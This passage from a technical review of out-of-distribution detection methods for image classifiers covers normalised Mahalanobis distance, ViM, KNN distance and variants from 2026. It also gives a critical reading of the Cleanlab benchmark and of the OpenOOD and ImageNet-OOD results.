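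Discarding the low-variance directions is also risky. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, recomputed the score for several networks using subsets of the directions. One vision transformer got its best FPR95 using mainly low-variance directions, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found on CIFAR-100.

### Normalising the embeddings first

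Müller and Hein asked why Mahalanobis distance works well on some ImageNet classifiers and badly on others of similar accuracy. They traced the problem to the length of the embeddings. If a class followed a Gaussian distribution in a thousand dimensions, its embeddings would all have nearly the same length. In a SwinV2 classifier, the lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes.

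A small example shows how this distorts the score. Suppose two equally common classes have these embeddings:

- Class A has an average of (20, 0) and a standard deviation of 4 in each direction.
- Class B has an average of (0, 5) and a standard deviation of 1 in each direction.

The shared variance is (16 + 1) / 2 = 8.5 in each direction, which is far too large for B. An OOD input at (3.5, 3.5) lies in a direction from the origin halfway between those of the two classes, but its squared distance from B's average is only 1.7. A member of A at (20, 8) is two standard deviations from A's average and has a squared distance of 7.5, so it looks more atypical than the OOD input.

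Mahalanobis++ divides every embedding by its length before computing the averages, the covariance and the distances. In the example, this gives both classes about the same spread. The OOD input now has a squared distance of about 29, compared with about 7 for the member of A.

Müller and Hein tested this explanation in several ways. On the SwinV2 classifier, long embeddings got high distances and short ones got low distances, whether the images were ID or OOD. Lengthening the OOD embeddings made them easier to detect, and shortening them made them harder to detect. Normalising also lowered a measure of how much the class variances differed from the shared variance, from 0.26 to 0.12.

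Normalisation also fixed a surprising failure to detect images of a single colour or simple noise, which can produce weak activations and therefore short embeddings. The SwinV2 classifier failed 10 of 17 tests on such images without normalisation and none with it, where failure means an FPR95 of at least 10%. Something similar may have happened in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), where Mahalanobis distance beat other scores on several kinds of altered brain recordings but did worse than chance after a high-pass filter, which removes part of the signal.

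Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets, normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped 41 of the classifiers. Two of the exceptions were vision transformers whose embedding lengths were already close to what a Gaussian would give, which fits the explanation. The third was a ResNet-50. Normalisation also lowered the average for the relative distance, from 41.8% to 38.9%, but the two corrections together still did worse than normalisation alone.

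The benefit may be smaller for other sets of networks. Janiak and colleagues tested 12 vision transformers, and normalisation lowered the average FPR95 only from 37.2% to 36.0%. They then divided each embedding by its length raised to a power β, where 0 leaves the embedding unchanged and 1 normalises it fully. The best β varied widely between networks and OOD datasets. Choosing β for each network from ID data alone lowered the average to 35.3%, so full normalisation had already achieved much of that reduction.

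### Virtual-logit matching

Virtual-logit matching (ViM), by Wang and colleagues, combines the embedding with the logits. Training embeddings vary mostly along a limited set of directions, and the part of an embedding outside those directions is its residual. A long residual suggests that the input is OOD. The logits may not reflect the residual, because the last layer can give some directions no weight.

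The method has five steps:

1. Shift the embeddings so that the last layer computes the logits without a constant term.
2. Find the D directions in which the shifted training embeddings are largest overall.
3. Remove those directions from the new input's embedding and measure the length r of what is left.
4. Multiply r by a constant α to get a virtual logit.
5. Add this logit to the real ones, apply softmax and use the virtual class's probability as the score.

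The constant α is the average maximum logit on the training data divided by the average residual length, which puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the largest real one. Ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking them by

α × r − log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

The second part, with its minus sign, is the energy score. ViM is therefore energy plus a term for the residual.

Suppose the average maximum logit is 10 and the average residual length is 2, so α is 5. Two inputs both have a log-sum-exp of 9, so energy alone would rank them equally, but their residual lengths are 1.5 and 3. Their virtual logits are therefore 7.5 and 15, and their scores are 18% and 99.8%.

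Wang and colleagues set D to 1,000 for embeddings with more than 1,500 numbers and to 512 for shorter ones, and other values made little difference. On an ImageNet classifier called BiT, the average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 90.9% for ViM, 86.6% for Mahalanobis distance, 84.1% for the residual alone and 78.5% for energy. On a vision transformer, ViM beat Mahalanobis distance by only 0.2 points.

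The residual is much better at detecting some inputs than others. Alone, it had an AUROC of 98% on close-up textures but 77% on photographs of plants, whose residuals were on average little more than half as long as those of the textures. On the plants, ViM reached 89%, while KL matching, which uses only probabilities, reached 93%. This helps reconcile ViM with the findings of Ren and colleagues, since low-variance directions can be very informative about inputs that look nothing like the training data and nearly useless for those that closely resemble it.

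### Variants from 2026

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use the distances to all the classes. They observed that an ID input is usually close to one class average and about equally far from all the others, so its distances have a high variance. The distances of OOD inputs tend to be more even. Their score is

smallest d_c − α × variance of d_c across classes

Suppose there are four classes and two inputs have the same smallest distance, 10. If the other three distances are all 50 for the first input and all 30 for the second, the variances are 300 and 75. With an α of 0.1, the scores are −20 and 2.5, so the second input ranks as more atypical.

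Kim and Yoon added this variance term to Mahalanobis++ and lowered the average FPR95 on three ImageNet classifiers from 47.4% to 44.7%. They chose α using OOD validation images. On a ResNet-50, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. A version based on a ratio did slightly better on that network and needs no α, which makes it more attractive to a deployer without OOD examples. The variance term helped least on a vision transformer whose embeddings had fewer dimensions than there were classes.

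Other variants change the embedding or the covariance:

- Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026), in *MM++*, return to using several layers. They join the embeddings of selected layers into one long vector and fit a single covariance to it, so the method can use relationships between layers and needs no OOD data.
- *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) gives each class its own covariance, but only within 16 directions. The distance ignores everything outside them, so the paper presents it as a supplement to other detectors.
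- *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) measures the normalised distance to the predicted class instead of the nearest one, which makes it easier to set a separate threshold for each class.

### Class averages or nearest neighbours

An average describes a class well only if its embeddings form a single cluster around it. Suppose half of a class's embeddings lie near (−3, 0) and half near (3, 0). The average is about (0, 0), where there are no training examples, yet an OOD input at that point gets a distance of about zero. KNN distance would detect the input, because the nearest training embeddings are about 3 away.

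A few mislabelled training examples affect the distance to class averages less than they affect KNN distance. Ten trucks mislabelled as horses can make KNN distance fail to flag new trucks, as in the earlier example with K = 10. Among 5,000 horses, those ten trucks move the class average by only 0.2% of the distance between trucks and horses.

Mahalanobis distance needs class labels to compute the class averages, while KNN distance and ViM don't need labels. The classifier's predictions can replace these labels. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) does this for an object detector, computing each average from the training detections that the detector assigned to that class.

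Mahalanobis distance also needs enough examples to estimate the covariance matrix, which has about 295,000 distinct entries for embeddings of 768 numbers. The matrix can be inverted only if the number of examples minus the number of classes is at least 768. With 150 classes, five examples per class are too few (750 − 150 = 600), but ten are enough (1,500 − 150 = 1,350). The classes usually share a covariance because a single class often has too few examples to estimate its own. ImageNet, for example, has at most 1,300 training images per class, too few for a separate covariance over 2,048 numbers.

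Shrinkage makes a poor covariance estimate usable by mixing it with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, the average variance is 2.125. A mix of 90% original variance and 10% average variance gives 3.81 and 0.44, which lowers the squared distance for the offset (0, 1.5) from 9 to 5.1. The Ledoit-Wolf method calculates the mixing percentage from the data.

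*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) found that shrinkage improved detection on every dataset with five examples per class. With 1,500 examples in total and 768-dimensional embeddings, the covariance estimate without shrinkage was competitive. Even with shrinkage, dividing by the variance hides the difference if OOD inputs differ mainly in high-variance directions. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) analyses this problem.

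Rare classes remain a problem even when all classes share a covariance. If a class has n training examples, the error in its average raises the expected squared distance of a new member from m to m × (1 + 1/n), where m is the number of values in the embedding. For m = 1,024, a class with 100 examples has an expected squared distance of 1,034, an increase of only 10 compared with a standard deviation of 45. With four examples, the expected squared distance is 1,280, so a threshold that accepts 95% of inputs from large classes would flag nearly every new member of the class.

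The methods differ most in storage and computation. The table gives approximate figures for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, assuming four bytes per number and an exact neighbour search.

| Score | Main assumption | Class labels | Storage | Multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN distance, all embeddings | ID inputs have close neighbours | No | 10.5 GB | 2.6 billion |
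| KNN distance, 1% of embeddings | The same | No | 105 MB | 26 million |
| Mahalanobis distance | Gaussian classes, one covariance | Yes | 25 MB | 6 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | The same, plus one Gaussian for all the data | Yes | 42 MB | 10 million |
| ViM, D = 1,000 | ID embeddings lie near a subspace | No | 8 MB | 2 million |

Normalising the embeddings adds almost nothing to these figures. If the deployer transforms the class averages once in advance, Mahalanobis distance takes one matrix multiplication and 1,000 ordinary distances per input. Wang and colleagues say it takes a lot of computation because it requires a distance to every class, but those distances add little to the about 4 billion multiplications needed to run the ResNet-50. Only an exact search through all the embeddings would add noticeably to that total.

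## What the Cleanlab benchmark tested and found

Kuan and Mueller compared eight scores on trained image classifiers and recommended KNN distance. Their workshop paper reports every AUROC, so readers can check each conclusion against the results. The results support the recommendation fairly well, but some of the wording around it overstates them.

### The design

Two of the five datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, contain small colour photographs. The other three contain greyscale images of digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and Roman numerals, which come from a 2021 competition on improving training data. Kuan and Mueller paired CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, MNIST with Roman numerals, and MNIST with Fashion-MNIST. They used each dataset in a pair once as the ID data and once as the OOD data, which makes six tests. They ran each test with a ResNet-50 and again with a Swin Transformer, for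 twelve in total.

They trained both networks on each ID dataset with AutoGluon, a package that automates model training and tuning. Swin was more accurate on all five datasets. The gap was widest on CIFAR-100, where Swin got 92.9% of test images right and the ResNet-50 got 82.9%. Neither network reached 80% accuracy on Roman numerals.

The eight scores were:

- MSP and entropy, without the class confidence correction that Cleanlab published later that year
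- Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance
- KNN distance with K = 10, and its variants KNN DistPred and KNN Prediction, which add the predicted probabilities
- isolation forest, which splits the embeddings at random values and treats a point as atypical if a few splits are enough to isolate it

The detectors had no OOD examples to learn from and scored one test image at a time. The table gives the AUROC of five scores in eight of the tests. It omits the four tests with classifiers trained on MNIST, where every score except isolation forest had an AUROC above 98%.

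| Classifier | ID data | OOD data | MSP | Entropy | Mahalanobis | Relative | KNN distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 96.9% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Swin | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 95.6% | 91.3% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
| Swin | Roman numerals | MNIST | 90.9% | 93.0% | 99.5% | 87.5% | 99.6% |
| Swin | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 91.4% | 93.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
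| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 92.7% | 93.2% | 87.0% | 93.2% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 80.0% | 69.9% | 83.4% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Roman numerals | MNIST | 87.5% | 92.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 73.7% | 74.0% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 94.5% |

### Consistent, but not always best

Excluding its two variants, KNN distance came first in six of the twelve tests, including one tie. The better argument for it is that it was never more than 5.2 points behind the best score, while relative Mahalanobis distance was as much as 12 points behind, plain Mahalanobis distance 13.6 and MSP 26.

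The ranking also depends on the network. With Swin, the six AUROCs average 99.0% for KNN distance, 98.3% for Mahalanobis distance and 96.6% for relative Mahalanobis distance. With the ResNet-50, relative Mahalanobis distance has the highest average at 95.9%, followed by KNN distance at 94.8% and Mahalanobis distance at 92.7%. Kuan and Mueller acknowledge this exception but give the Swin results more weight, because Swin is more accurate and earlier studies also favoured transformers for detecting OOD images. This weighting is reasonable for someone picking a new classifier, but someone who already runs a ResNet-50 has good reason to try the relative distance as well.

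The relative distance failed badly only once, when the Swin classifier for Roman numerals was given MNIST digits. Plain Mahalanobis distance reached 99.5% on the same embeddings, so the embeddings did separate digits from numerals, and subtracting the distance to the overall average removed much of that separation. The paper doesn't explain the failure, but one would expect it if the digits were unusual mainly in directions that all the numeral classes share.

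### Do embeddings beat predictions?

Kuan and Mueller conclude that methods using embeddings "reliably" outperform MSP and entropy. Their results support this for KNN distance, which beat both in all twelve tests, but not for embedding methods in general. Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP in three of the four CIFAR tests, by almost nine points in one of them. Isolation forest did worse than MSP in ten of the twelve tests, and its AUROC was only 59% on the Swin classifier for CIFAR-100.

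The size of the advantage also varied widely. In the eight greyscale tests, KNN distance beat entropy by 5.5 points on average, and by 20.5 points when the ResNet-50 trained on clothing received digits. In the four CIFAR tests, the average lead was 0.9 points. For CIFAR-100 classifiers given CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.1 points with Swin and 0.4 with the ResNet-50. This evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a large gain over entropy when OOD inputs look much like the training data. On the same pair of datasets, replacing the ResNet-50 with Swin raised AUROC by 15 points for KNN distance and 16 for MSP, far more than switching between those two scores did with either network.

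Kuan and Mueller also "hesitate to recommend" any detector that relies only on the predictions of an arbitrary classifier. They tested two such detectors, MSP and entropy. They did not test ODIN or any score that uses the logits, such as energy, the maximum logit or ViM. In tests by Sun and colleagues, energy had a higher AUROC than MSP on CIFAR-10 and a higher AUROC than KNN distance on ImageNet, so it might well have narrowed the gap.

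### Entropy and the combined scores

Entropy had a higher AUROC than MSP in all twelve tests, so Kuan and Mueller called it a "universally superior drop-in replacement". The lead ranged from 0.01 to 4.9 points, with a median of about half a point. Replacing MSP with entropy is good advice because it requires nothing extra, but ten trained networks are too few to support "universally". *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* did not find that entropy was always better across a larger set of networks.

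Appending the predicted probabilities to the embedding never changed the AUROC of KNN distance by more than 0.11 points. KNN Prediction did worse than plain KNN distance in every test. It performed similarly to entropy, which it beat in nine tests and by 0.3 points on average.

The benchmark shows only that two particular combinations of embeddings and predictions don't help, and one of them barely changes the score. Kuan and Mueller conclude more broadly that predictions add little once a detector uses the embedding well. But NNGuide, which combines nearest neighbours with energy, later did clearly better than KNN distance on ImageNet.

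### When the number of neighbours matters

Kuan and Mueller call the KNN scores "quite stable" over the choice of K, and in Cleanlab's later summary Tkachenko and Mueller write that KNN distance is "not too sensitive" to it. This holds for Swin, where going from 5 neighbours to 100 never changed the AUROC of KNN distance by more than 0.4 points. With the ResNet-50, the AUROC changed by more than that in two tests.

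| Classifier | ID data | OOD data | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 | K = 100 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% | 76.9% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 95.1% | 94.5% | 94.1% | 91.1% | 74.0% |
| Swin | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| Swin | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 93.8% |

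Both ResNet-50 results fall by four points between K = 5 and K = 100. On CIFAR-100, this reverses the paper's main finding. KNN distance practically ties with entropy at K = 15 and is worse than both entropy and MSP at K = 100. Small classes might explain the drop on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, but Fashion-MNIST shows the same drop with 6,000 per class. The smallest K tested was the best in both cases, so an even smaller one might have done better.

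KNN Prediction can instead improve as K grows. Its AUROC on MNIST digits rose from 90.1% at K = 5 to 94.5% at K = 100 with the ResNet-50 trained on Roman numerals.

### What the design leaves open

Many of the tests are easy. MSP, the weakest of the common scores, separates the OOD images almost perfectly when the classifier was trained on MNIST, so a third of the benchmark hardly distinguishes good methods from mediocre ones. Fashion-MNIST and MNIST are clearly far-OOD for each other. KNN distance on the ResNet-50 also separated digits from Roman numerals with an AUROC of 100.0% in both directions, even though both are handwriting. The two collections probably differ in some obvious visual way unrelated to which symbols they contain. Only the CIFAR tests resemble near-OOD detection, and they use tiny photographs and at most 100 classes.

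The paper reports one AUROC per test, with no repeated training runs or error bars. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, KNN distance leads entropy by 0.4 points. An AUROC near 80% has a standard error of about 0.3 points when it is computed from 10,000 in-distribution and 10,000 out-of-distribution test images. The difference between two scores is less noisy because both methods rank the same images, but retraining the network could change it by an unknown amount. The 20-point lead on Fashion-MNIST is much less likely to be due to chance. The paper also doesn't report whether or how the networks were pretrained. Swin's 98.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that it started from weights learned on a larger dataset, which may have included the supposedly unknown classes.

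Kuan and Mueller say they use AUROC to gauge precision and recall, but AUROC doesn't measure either one at a particular threshold. They report no metric that does, such as FPR95.

Cleanlab claims more in its announcements than in the paper. A post on a machine learning forum, *Easy ways to detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, says the simple methods work "just as effectively" as complex algorithms and apply directly to any type of data with an embedding or a trained classifier. The benchmark covers only images and includes none of the generative models that Tkachenko and Mueller give as the typical complex alternative. One can compute KNN distance for text or audio embeddings, but the benchmark does not test how well this detects out-of-distribution text or audio.

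### A retest on aerial photographs

In *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, Dimitrić, Risojević and Simić (2023) applied Kuan and Mueller's score to harder images and measured FPR95 as well as AUROC. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 27 mostly urban classes of aerial scenes, such as airports and railway stations, with 500 training images per class. In the first test, the OOD images came from 18 mostly rural classes in the same collection. The second used photographs of food, and the third used Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. The fourth took both ID and OOD scenes from another aerial collection.

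They trained the classifier in four ways, with or without image augmentation and with or without a falling learning rate. KNN distance with K = 5 beat MSP on both measures in all 16 comparisons. With the most accurate classifier and the rural scenes, the AUROC was 95.8% for KNN distance and 91.3% for MSP. The difference in FPR95 was larger, at 20.8% for KNN distance and 49.6% for MSP. On food photographs, FPR95 was 1.0% for KNN distance and 46.6% for MSP. This evidence from larger images and a less artificial task supports Kuan and Mueller's recommendation, although the study compared KNN distance only with MSP.

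Covariate shift lowered the AUROC of both scores. When the familiar and unfamiliar scenes both came from the other collection, the AUROC with the same classifier was 86.7% for KNN distance and 83.7% for MSP.

AUROC alone is also a poor guide to choosing K. As K varied from 1 to 200, the AUROC averaged over the four tests stayed between 94.6% and 95.5%, but the average FPR95 ranged from 13.8% to 19.2%. On Imagenette, raising K from 2 to 200 lowered AUROC by only two points but increased FPR95 from 3.5% to 18.2%. On the rural scenes, FPR95 instead fell from 24.0% at K = 1 to 15.0% at K = 100. Dimitrić and colleagues found little difference in the average between K = 1 and K = 50, so Cleanlab's default of ten seems safe. However, the best K depends on OOD inputs that the deployer usually doesn't have.

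### Beyond image classification

The same kind of score also works on some data that Cleanlab did not test. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied networks that identify tumours from DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA. Their score was the mean straight-line distance to five neighbours, a method they credit to Sun and colleagues.

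For a sarcoma classifier given brain tumours, KNN distance had an AUROC of 97.4% and Mahalanobis distance only 60.7%. The classifier had 832 training samples across 65 classes, which is very little data for estimating the covariance of 500 embedding values. The best method, at 97.5%, summarised each class by a single main direction and checked whether the new embedding aligned with any of these directions. When Alom and colleagues instead gave sarcomas to a brain tumour classifier, that method scored 95.7% and KNN distance 95.1%.

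*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, tests 17 detectors, including the average distance to 20 or 50 neighbours. These networks predict quantities instead of classes, so they have no softmax probabilities for computing MSP or entropy.

### DataEval's detector

The clearest direct use of the paper's method outside Cleanlab is in DataEval, an open-source Python library for checking computer vision datasets, developed with funding from the US government's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to DataEval's *Change Log*, its developers added a KNN detector in version 0.87.0. The current documentation cites Kuan and Mueller's paper as the basis for the method. The detector keeps their main choices, averaging the cosine distances to ten neighbours, and adds a threshold, by default the 95th percentile of the scores on the reference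 data.

The documentation also cites *Safe AI for coral reefs*, a benchmark of OOD detectors on images from reef surveys, but gives none of its results. The citation shows interest in using the method for ecological work, but not how accurate the detector is on reef images.

DataEval's developers recommend the detector for a wider range of embeddings than Kuan and Mueller tested. Their guide, *Out of distribution data*, suggests using it with general-purpose networks such as CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. Its examples include flagging unusual images for content moderation and finding rare species in camera-trap pictures. Every embedding in Kuan and Mueller's benchmark came from a network trained to classify the ID dataset. They say this training groups the ID images by class, which is visible in their two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, and makes OOD images easier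 to tell apart. A general-purpose network may group images by something else, such as background or camera angle. The guide warns that performance depends heavily on embedding quality, so a team using CLIP would need to test the detector on its own images before relying on the benchmark's AUROCs.

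## Comparing the methods on standard academic benchmarks

Kuan and Mueller's tests used small images and at most 100 classes. OpenOOD v1.5 extends to ImageNet's 1,000 classes and covers about 40 methods, 20 of them post-hoc. On near-OOD data, KNN distance has the best AUROC of the post-hoc methods for CIFAR-10 but does worse than MSP for ImageNet. Other researchers have found faults in the test data that make some of the figures less informative than they look.

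### How OpenOOD keeps the comparison fair

Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of ID and OOD datasets, which makes published figures hard to compare. Their benchmark fixes the datasets and the way of choosing each method's settings. For CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

1. Train three ResNet-18 classifiers on the 50,000 training images.
2. Set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 ID test images for choosing settings and keep the other 9,000 for the test.
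3. Use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show objects, as near-OOD data. Use handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and photographs of places as far-OOD data.
4. Remove images that overlap with the known classes (1,203 from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the places).
5. Choose settings using the ID validation images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that do not appear in the test.
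6. Average the AUROC over the datasets in each group and over the three classifiers.

The ImageNet-1K test has weaker safeguards. It uses one pretrained ResNet-50, so it doesn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. The OOD validation images come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the far-OOD test sets. Zhang and colleagues say that the validation and test classes never overlap, but tuning a method on these images may still improve its test results because images in the collection share a general look. The other far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, which shows plants, and Textures. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 images.

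### ReAct and ASH

Two of the strongest methods on ImageNet change the network's activations before computing a score. ReAct caps every value in the embedding, then computes the logits and usually the energy from the capped values. Suppose a class's logit is the sum of three embedding values. An ID embedding of (3, 2, 3) gives a logit of 8, and an OOD embedding of (1, 1, 9) gives 11, so the OOD input looks more typical. Capping the values at 3 changes the OOD embedding to (1, 1, 3) and lowers its logit to 5, while the ID logit stays at 8.

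ASH sets most of an input's activations at a late layer to zero, keeping only the largest. The ASH-B version gives the remaining activations the same value, and the ASH-S version multiplies them by a common factor. The rest of the network then computes logits from these activations, and the usual score is the energy of those logits. Both versions need access to the classifier's internal layers.

### The results

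The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for near-OOD and then far-OOD data. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K and uses the same OOD datasets.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| MSP with temperature | 88.1 / 91.0 | 80.9 / 78.7 | 83.7 / 90.8 | 77.1 / 87.6 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
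| Maximum logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 81.1 / 79.7 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| KL matching | 79.2 / 82.7 | 76.6 / 76.2 | 80.8 / 88.5 | 76.6 / 87.6 |
| KNN distance | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
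| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 75.0 / 81.7 | 78.7 / 91.3 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

On near-OOD data, KNN distance beats MSP by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, nearly ties with it on CIFAR-100, and trails it by 1.8 points on ImageNet-200 and 4.9 on ImageNet-1K. On far-OOD data, it beats MSP by 2 to 5 points on all four benchmarks. These results support the recommendation of KNN distance for inputs that look clearly different from the training data, but not for unfamiliar classes that resemble many known ones.

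The number of classes may be part of the reason. With 1,000 known classes, an unknown object's embedding is more likely to be close to one of them. The benchmark doesn't isolate this effect, because the network also changes from a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200 to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K.

ASH is an even clearer example of how poorly a method's ranking on one dataset predicts its ranking on another. It has the highest AUROC in both ImageNet-1K groups but is almost 13 points below MSP on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling is the only method in the table that beats MSP in all eight comparisons, though never by more than 2.3 points. Relative Mahalanobis distance is also fairly safe, since it never trails MSP by more than 2.1 points.

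Near-OOD data is sometimes easier to detect than far-OOD data. On CIFAR-100, every score in the table that uses only the probabilities or logits does slightly better on near-OOD data, while KNN distance, ViM and both Mahalanobis distances do better on far-OOD data.

Small differences on ImageNet-1K are weak evidence that one method is better than another. On ImageNet-200, the standard deviation of the near-OOD AUROC across three training runs was 0.06 points for MSP but almost 1 point for ReAct. ReAct's 1.4-point lead over MSP on ImageNet-1K comes from a single network and could easily shrink with another.

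### The ranking changes with the network

Zhang and colleagues also tested two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Both classify ImageNet with about 81% accuracy, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50, so the researchers expected them to detect OOD inputs better. They found no clear advantage overall, although the performance of individual methods changed a great deal. On their leaderboard, plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 79.0% on near-OOD data and 92.6% on far-OOD data with ViT-B/16, compared with 55.4% and 74.3% with the ResNet-50. ReAct and ASH performed much worse on the transformers. The researchers suspect that most post-hoc methods suit convolutional networks because their designers developed them on such networks.

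A newer comparison in *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested detectors on a ResNet-50, a larger Swin transformer and the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt. The table gives the average AUROC over five far-OOD datasets.

| Score | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.0% | 81.8% | 74.3% |
| GEN | 87.2% | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| Energy | 87.0% | 62.5% | 87.3% |
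| KNN distance | 81.8% | 87.0% | 86.8% |
| ViM | 86.6% | 85.6% | 87.8% |
| ReAct | 92.4% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| ASH-S | 94.3% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Best DAVIS combination | 95.0% | 91.6% | 90.2% |

ASH-S falls from excellent to far worse than chance with Swin-B, where it ranks a random OOD image as more typical than a random ID image about five times in six. Hassan and colleagues attribute such failures to the newer networks' activation functions and normalisation layers. GEN's score varies by less than a point across the three networks. The figures for GEN and ViM come from another paper, so small differences between them and the other rows may not be meaningful.

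DAVIS changes how the network forms its embedding. A convolutional network usually computes each embedding value by averaging a feature's activation over all positions in the image. DAVIS adds a multiple of the standard deviation over those positions, so a feature that is strong in one place counts for more. The deployer then applies an existing score, such as KNN distance, to the new embedding. The paper shows results with the best score for each network, which was KNN distance for Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B and SCALE, a relative of ASH, for the ResNet-50. These scores were chosen using the test results, so the last row of the table probably overstates performance somewhat.

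### Detecting new classes or changed appearance

The standard tests take the training images and the ID test images from the same collection. When Zhang and colleagues added images of known classes with a changed appearance to the ID test set, MSP's AUROC fell sharply, as described earlier. Most other detectors also lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. The smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%, was for a method that isn't post-hoc, because it trains the classifier with groups of related classes.

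Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, asked whether the detectors respond more to new classes or to changed appearance. They needed new classes in the same style as ImageNet-1K, so they selected 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, which came from the same collection process. They excluded:

- broader and narrower versions of the known classes, such as "frozen dessert" when "ice cream" is known;
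- all living things, because the labels of animals and plants overlap in inconsistent ways;
- classes that people can't reliably tell apart in photographs, such as violas and violins.

They then tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. In the first three columns below, every image of a known class counts as ID. ImageNet-R contains restyled images of known classes. In the last column, only the ImageNet-1K images that the classifier labels correctly count as ID, so the detector also has to flag the classifier's mistakes.

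| Score | ImageNet-1K and OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD | Mistakes and ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 82.5% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% | 81.0% |
| KNN distance | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% | 55.0% |

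ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different collection, but does slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD, where no score beats MSP by more than a point. Every AUROC in the third column is below 50%, so the detectors tend to rank a known class in an unfamiliar style as more atypical than a new class in a familiar style. MSP makes this error less often than the others.

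A single photograph shows the same weakness. The classifier correctly recognised an ostrich, and ViM ranked the image as more typical than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in, the classifier was still 98% confident that it was an ostrich, but ViM ranked the image as more typical than only 62% of ImageNet-OOD. They also applied detectors to networks with random weights, which have learned no classes, so the AUROC should be about 50%. It was about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors still flagged blurred images as OOD. The blur alone must have changed the activations enough to affect the scores.

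The last column shows why papers disagree about whether newer scores improve on MSP. MSP and the maximum logit rank the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically. The maximum logit does slightly better in the second column because it gives misclassified ID images more typical scores. This helps with finding new classes but makes unreliable predictions harder to catch.

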